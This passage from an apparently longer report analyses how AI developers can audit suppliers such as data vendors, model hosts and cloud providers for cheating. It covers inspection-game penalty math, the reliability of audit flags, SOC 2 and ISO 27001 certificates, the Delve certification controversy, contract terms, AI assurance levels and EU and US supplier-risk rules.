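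In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the best rate of ticket checks on public transport is the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, for example, inspectors should check one passenger in 20. At equilibrium, fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich checked tickets at about the right rate, but in 1997 its city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare-dodgers spotted the inspectors before they could check tickets. A host that recognises an auditor's test questions can avoid being caught in a similar way.

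Avenhaus also notes that an inspector should check more often where there is more to gain from cheating. If a data vendor's penalty is the same for every task, and cheating saves ten times as much on a $2,000 task as on a $200 one, the developer should be ten times as likely to catch cheating on the $2,000 task.

### What a flag means when cheating is rare

Suppose 5% of 1,000 suppliers cheat, and an audit has a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 0.69 is the power *API-TAIL* measured in one of its tests with a tenth of the answers substituted, and 5% is the limit it used for calibration. On average, the audit flags 34.5 of the 50 cheats and 47.5 of the 950 honest suppliers, so only 42% of flagged suppliers are guilty. In general, if c is the share of suppliers that cheat, w the power and a the false-alarm rate, the guilty share of flagged suppliers is

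c × w / [c × w + (1 − c) × a]

Lowering the false-alarm rate makes flags much more reliable. In the same test, the highest false-alarm rate for any honest host was 0.2%. At that rate, 95% of flagged suppliers would be guilty.

A second audit can also help, depending on how the developer uses it and whether its mistakes are independent of the first audit's. The table assumes both audits have the same power and false-alarm rate.

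| When the developer accuses a supplier | Cheats accused, out of 50 | Honest suppliers accused, out of 950 | Share of accused who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit flags it | 34.5 | 47.5 | 42% |
| Two independent audits both flag it | 23.8 | 2.4 | 91% |
| Either of two independent audits flags it | 45.2 | 92.6 | 33% |
| The same test flags it twice, and repeats every false alarm | 23.8 | 47.5 | 33% |

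The last row is a worst case, but something like it could easily happen. An honest host with unusual settings may fail the same test every time, while a cheating host that substitutes at random may pass on the second try, so repeating the test could make an accusation less reliable. An independent check should use different evidence, such as the token counts on the bill.

Requiring two independent flags lets more cheats escape, so the penalty must be larger. Under the condition (q − a) × L > g, the minimum penalty for a gain of $1 million rises from about $1.56 million to $2.11 million. But the average cost to an honest supplier falls from about $78,000 to $5,300 per audit, because false accusations are much rarer. The supplier would probably charge less to accept this smaller risk, so the developer might save money by paying for the second audit.

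The more suppliers the policy deters, the more likely it is that any given flag is a false alarm. If the penalty deterred every supplier, every flag would be a false alarm, yet the developer would still have to act on flags to keep the threat believable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which works out the best audit policies for a related problem, leaves noisy or partial verification for future work.

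A developer also needs to know how much its audits miss. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* proposes secretly reviewing a random sample of the work the auditor passed. A developer could do the same with deliveries that passed its audits, using a slower and more thorough check.

### When a penalty is not enough

If a contract caps the penalty at $500,000, no amount of auditing will deter a supplier that gains $1 million from misuse, because it would still profit if the developer caught it every time. A small vendor's penalty is likewise capped at what it can pay.

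A deposit ensures that the supplier can pay the penalty, but tying up the money is expensive. If the developer inspects only 10 of 1,000 items, the deposit must be $10.4 million. If capital costs the supplier 10% a year, holding that deposit would cost about $1 million a year, which the supplier would probably add to its price. Inspecting 100 items would reduce that cost to about $150,000, so the extra 90 inspections would be worth making if they cost less than about $9,800 each.

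Losing future business can serve as part of the penalty. If a supplier expects to make $700,000 a year from a developer for another three years, that income is worth about $1.7 million today at a 10% discount rate, which alone would exceed the $1.53 million needed with 100 inspections. But the threat weakens towards the end of the contract. In Qazi's model, a supplier that fails an audit goes on probation at lower pay and has to pass several audits to return to full pay. A supplier that has just started probation has the least to lose from failing again, so it may need a larger deposit or closer checks.

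The threat to cancel also depends on whether the developer can buy elsewhere. A developer that can't replace several hundred thousand GPUs is unlikely to cancel over a small diversion, and the supplier knows it. Qazi's protocols avoid this problem by automatically taking the penalty from a deposit. A developer could ask a third party to hold the deposit and pay it out after a failed audit, but that wouldn't replace the missing GPUs.

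Some harms are larger than any deposit a supplier could afford, as Coinbase's losses probably were. A penalty can also fall on someone other than the wrongdoer. At Coinbase, individual support agents took the bribes, but a contract penalty would have fallen on their employer. That can encourage the employer to supervise its staff, but it may not deter an agent who plans to quit.

If cheating doesn't make a failed audit more likely, q − a is zero, and Qazi proves that no penalty based only on passing or failing can deter it. For example, multiplying the penalty by ten would not deter a vendor from secretly reselling an exclusive dataset while delivering the original intact.

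The developer needs a different source of evidence, such as a test purchase or a tip from a worker. If such sources had a 2% chance of exposing a secret sale worth $1 million to the vendor, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter it. A vendor with fewer than 20 employees probably couldn't pay that, so the developer would do better to limit how much of its most valuable data any one vendor holds.

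## Certificates, contract rights and public rules

Most buyers rely on an outside auditor to vouch for how a supplier protects information, usually in a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and few test every supplier themselves.

### What the documents cover

American accountants write SOC 2 reports under the standards of their professional body, the AICPA. The supplier describes its systems and its controls, such as closing a worker's account on the day they leave. The accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant, then shows the report to its customers.

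Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. A cloud company with a good written rule for reviewing who can reach its customers' disks could pass a Type I audit without ever having done a review. A Type II audit should catch this, because the auditor asks for records of the reviews.

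Even a Type II report covers only a past period. If that period ended in June and a developer signs a contract in December, nobody has audited the six months in between. Suppliers often provide a letter stating that nothing important has changed since the period ended, but the auditor doesn't check that letter.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The supplier pays a certification body to audit it and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The certificate is often a single page naming the parts of the company it covers. A SOC 2 Type II report lists each test and its result, so it is more useful to a buyer who reads it.

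Neither document is designed to detect resale, substitution or reassigned capacity. Both mainly cover access that the supplier didn't authorise, but a vendor that sells an exclusive environment to a rival has authorised the sale, and may still manage its passwords and backups properly. Similarly, a cloud company can wipe a GPU correctly before secretly giving it to another customer, and a host can run a compressed model on a secure server.

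Two optional parts of SOC 2 come closer to covering misuse by a supplier. Confidentiality covers promises about customers' information, and processing integrity covers whether a system does its work completely and accurately. But the auditor tests the controls in the supplier's own description. If a model host's description doesn't include a check that it serves the advertised weights, the auditor probably won't test for that.

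A developer can instead ask for an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an accountant carries out specified tests and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. For example, the accountant could pick 50 delivered tasks at random and try to match each to a payment to a doctor. For a cloud company, the accountant could compare repair records with power readings for 20 randomly chosen racks. The supplier would still have to agree to give the accountant access to its records.

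### LiteLLM's certificates

LiteLLM held a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate when hackers reached Mercor through it in March 2026. It had obtained them through Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, according to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. About a week before the attack, an anonymous Delve customer had publicly accused Delve of producing fake audit reports.

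The customer, writing as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, analysed files linked from a spreadsheet that had leaked the previous December. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, and 493 contained the same oddly worded sentence about scanning devices. Some drafts contained the auditor's test results and conclusions before the company being audited had supplied a description of itself. One report gave the company's name as random letters, such as "sdf", that someone had entered.

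The identical test results are stronger evidence than the shared sentence. All 259 Type II reports stated that the company had no security incidents, significant staff changes or departing customers, so the auditor couldn't test the related controls. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping every customer during its audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. Even at 99%, it would be only 7%. The statement about incidents was also missing the same word in every report.

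DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions and that audit firms, mostly operating from India, signed them without doing real tests. The price also raises doubts. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the two audits.

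Delve denied the accusation in *Response to Misleading Claims*, writing that its platform collects evidence and drafts the report, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final version. It added that customers could choose their own auditor, and that reports overlap because companies adopt the same standard controls. Shared controls could explain why hundreds of reports describe the same security measures, but not why hundreds of audits had the same results. DeepDelver also compared some drafts with the final versions and found no difference except the auditor's signature.

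Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic in a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, which said that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms, stopping any automation involved in audits, and offering active customers free re-audits. These steps suggest that Delve had doubts about some of the earlier work, though they don't amount to admitting fraud.

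Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the spreadsheet for a smear campaign. If so, the attacker may have committed a crime, but the spreadsheet was Delve's own. His complaint that the posts contained fabricated claims and data taken out of context is therefore more relevant to the accusation against Delve than how the files got out.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, which Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described as "parting ways". No court had found Delve liable by mid-April 2026. AllMind AI's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that LiteLLM left Delve and said it would get certified again through a competitor, Vanta, with an independent auditor checking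 its controls.

A proper audit might not have prevented the breach. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM identified three weaknesses that made it worse. Several projects shared one build system, that system held permanent passwords for publishing new versions, and it automatically used the newest version of Trivy. A careful auditor might well have questioned the passwords but could easily have overlooked the automatic updates, since SOC 2 doesn't prescribe how a company must manage each tool.

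Mercor was not a Delve customer. A proposed class action in Texas nevertheless names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker, and alleges that LiteLLM showed its certificates to users such as Mercor as proof of good security (ComplianceHub.Wiki). Another suit alleges that Mercor failed to encrypt sensitive data or require two-factor authentication. A SOC 2 auditor would normally examine both safeguards. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

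Companies that rely on a certificate may be legally liable if it turns out to be unfounded, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Mercor's clients were one step further removed, so a developer that asked Mercor for a SOC 2 report would probably never have seen LiteLLM's.

Buyers can catch some weak reports by reading them. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends checking which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests looking up the auditor independently and being suspicious of several certificates obtained within 60 days for under $15,000. A reader could have noticed in a few minutes that one report in DeepDelver's collection claimed to cover all five SOC 2 categories but contained tests for only one.

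A large developer with reports from 50 suppliers can compare the text of the test results, which most buyers can't do. If several auditors made the same grammatical mistake, the developer can ask why.

### Terms worth negotiating

A developer usually needs a contractual right to check anything outside the supplier's report. The table lists the contract terms most relevant to diversion, withholding, substitution and misuse.

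| Term | What it should settle | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Who may inspect which records and sites, and at how much notice | The supplier prepares for the visit |
| Exclusivity | Which files it covers, for how long, and whether near-copies count | The supplier reuses what it learned |
| Separate client teams | Who may not work for named competitors, and for how long | Workers change employer |
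| Subcontractor list | Who else handles the work, and whether the developer may object | The list leaves out software such as LiteLLM |
| Breach notice | A deadline that starts when the supplier first suspects a breach | The supplier delays writing down its suspicion |
| Deletion | Which copies the supplier must delete, including backups | The supplier keeps one secretly |
| Step-in rights | When the developer may take over a failing service | A lender or landlord has a prior claim on the equipment |

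The public record of AI contracts covers few of these. SpaceX's summary of its lease to Anthropic, for example, contains nothing on inspecting the site.

EU privacy law makes some of these terms compulsory when a supplier handles personal data for a client. The contract must allow audits, require the client's permission for subcontractors, and require the supplier to delete or return the data when the work ends. OpenAI can therefore cite the law when it negotiates with a supplier that handles European users' conversations, but not when the supplier handles only grading instructions, which may be more valuable to a competitor but usually contain no personal data.

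Suppliers can't easily enforce the separation of client teams once an employee leaves. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a Scale employee stole documents while Mercor was recruiting that employee. If the allegation is true, separating client teams might have limited which files the employee could take, but an alert for unusual downloads would have been more useful.

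Step-in rights need preparation. A developer can't take over a simulated office program if only the vendor has the source code, so the vendor would have to deposit an up-to-date copy with a third party. Taking over a data centre is much harder, because the developer would need staff who can run it and the agreement of any bank that lent money against the GPUs.

A supplier whose services are scarce can avoid an inspection by offering its existing reports instead. Under Amazon's standard data-protection terms, cloud customers exercise their audit right by asking Amazon to carry out its usual outside audits. Amazon has a reasonable argument for this, because thousands of inspectors walking through its data centres would be a security risk. But Amazon sets the scope of those audits, so a developer still has no way to find out whether someone else used its reserved GPUs.

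The supplier can also agree to an audit right that is nearly useless, such as one visit a year at 60 days' notice. A developer with little bargaining power might do better to ask instead for records the supplier can easily provide, such as hourly power readings for each rack. It could also share an auditor with the supplier's other customers. The European Banking Authority, in its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, allowed banks to do this and told them not to rely over time only on certificates and suppliers' reports for important services.

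### Levels of assurance

An audit report of "no problems found" means little unless the buyer knows how thoroughly the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that thoroughness. The levels are meant for audits of AI developers' safety and security, but some of the methods would also work on suppliers.

| Level | Auditor's access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
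|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks of testing one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Obvious failures and glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Intentional concealment, or practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of logs, records of compute use and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud, or problems outside the sample |
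| AAL-3, high | Several years of access to all models, staff and relevant decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties, or tampered monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous monitoring, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Entirely new ways of cheating, or unknown flaws in the cryptography |

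Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Much of an AAL-1 audit tests whether a model can do dangerous things, which has no equivalent at a staffing agency. The levels are more useful to a supplier's customers for showing what the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption fails if a vendor secretly resells an exclusive dataset and keeps the sale out of the invoices the auditor reads.

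AAL-2 audits would be better at finding carelessness. An auditor who compared policies with practice could have found Scale's public documents, for example, or accounts that still worked after a contractor left.

The methods for checking computing power carry over best to suppliers. An AAL-3 auditor uses complete records of compute to look for training runs that a developer has hidden, and could use the same records to find another customer's job on a GPU the developer has reserved. A developer that rents its chips may have to get many of these records from its cloud suppliers before an AAL-3 audit. The AAL-2 check that the audited model is the one in use resembles the tests for whether a host has substituted a different model.

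None of the four levels includes a specific test for data resale. AAL-4 comes closest, with several independent teams, full access to the organisation, and rewards for insiders who report theft or unaccounted compute.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Under the extended lease, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or roughly $37 billion a year. Spending $5 million a year on audits would add about 0.01% to that, so the obstacle is SpaceX's consent rather than the cost. For an environment vendor that earns $2 million a year from a client, an AAL-1 audit would cost 15–30% of the contract. A few test purchases would be cheaper than an audit and more likely to expose resale.

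The proposal also differs from ordinary certification in two ways that would help buyers. Findings would lapse when something important changed. For a supplier, that might be a new owner, as at Scale AI, or a new subcontractor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors affects what they report. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report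 that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

### Public rules on supplier risk

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. If developers of the most capable models sign it, they agree to protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as hackers, keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights, and run background checks on contractors who could access them. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, such as stolen weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, so they need their suppliers to report breaches to them even sooner.

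But the code binds developers, not their suppliers. xAI signed the security chapter before it became part of SpaceX, and that commitment covers Grok's weights but doesn't extend to the copies of Claude on SpaceX's machines. The code also doesn't address vendors that resell training tasks or cloud companies that reassign GPUs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes detailed guidance on supply-chain risk. It covers reviewing suppliers, agreeing on how they will report problems, and passing security requirements down to subcontractors. The institute's catalogue of security controls also includes inspecting equipment at random for tampering. This guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, though a government contract may require parts of it.

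Even federal agencies were slow to adopt such practices. In 2020, GAO found that none of the 23 agencies it examined had fully carried out all seven basic practices for managing technology suppliers, and 14 had carried out none. Other US measures, such as the remote-access rule for chips and Dagher's proposed limits on data sales, restrict whom a supplier may serve but wouldn't stop it from cheating an American customer.

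The EU goes furthest in banking. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to put audit, access and exit rights into contracts for important technology services. It also lets European regulators directly oversee suppliers that many financial companies depend on. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic.

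The regulators can demand documents, inspect the supplier's sites and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion a year in revenue, that is about $2.7 million a day. The recommendations aren't binding, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the supplier.

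Regulators use these powers to keep financial services running. An inspector who found that a cloud company had lent an AI developer's idle GPUs to someone else would have little reason to act unless the loan affected a bank. However, an AI developer that sells an important service to banks may have to give them audit rights. It can then tell its own cloud supplier that it needs matching rights to keep those customers.

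An early trial suggests that listing suppliers is difficult. In 2024, about 1,000 financial companies submitted practice versions of their legally required register of technology contracts. Only 6.5% passed all 116 data checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. The trial tested only whether the companies had filled in the register properly, so it did not show whether any supplier was cheating them.
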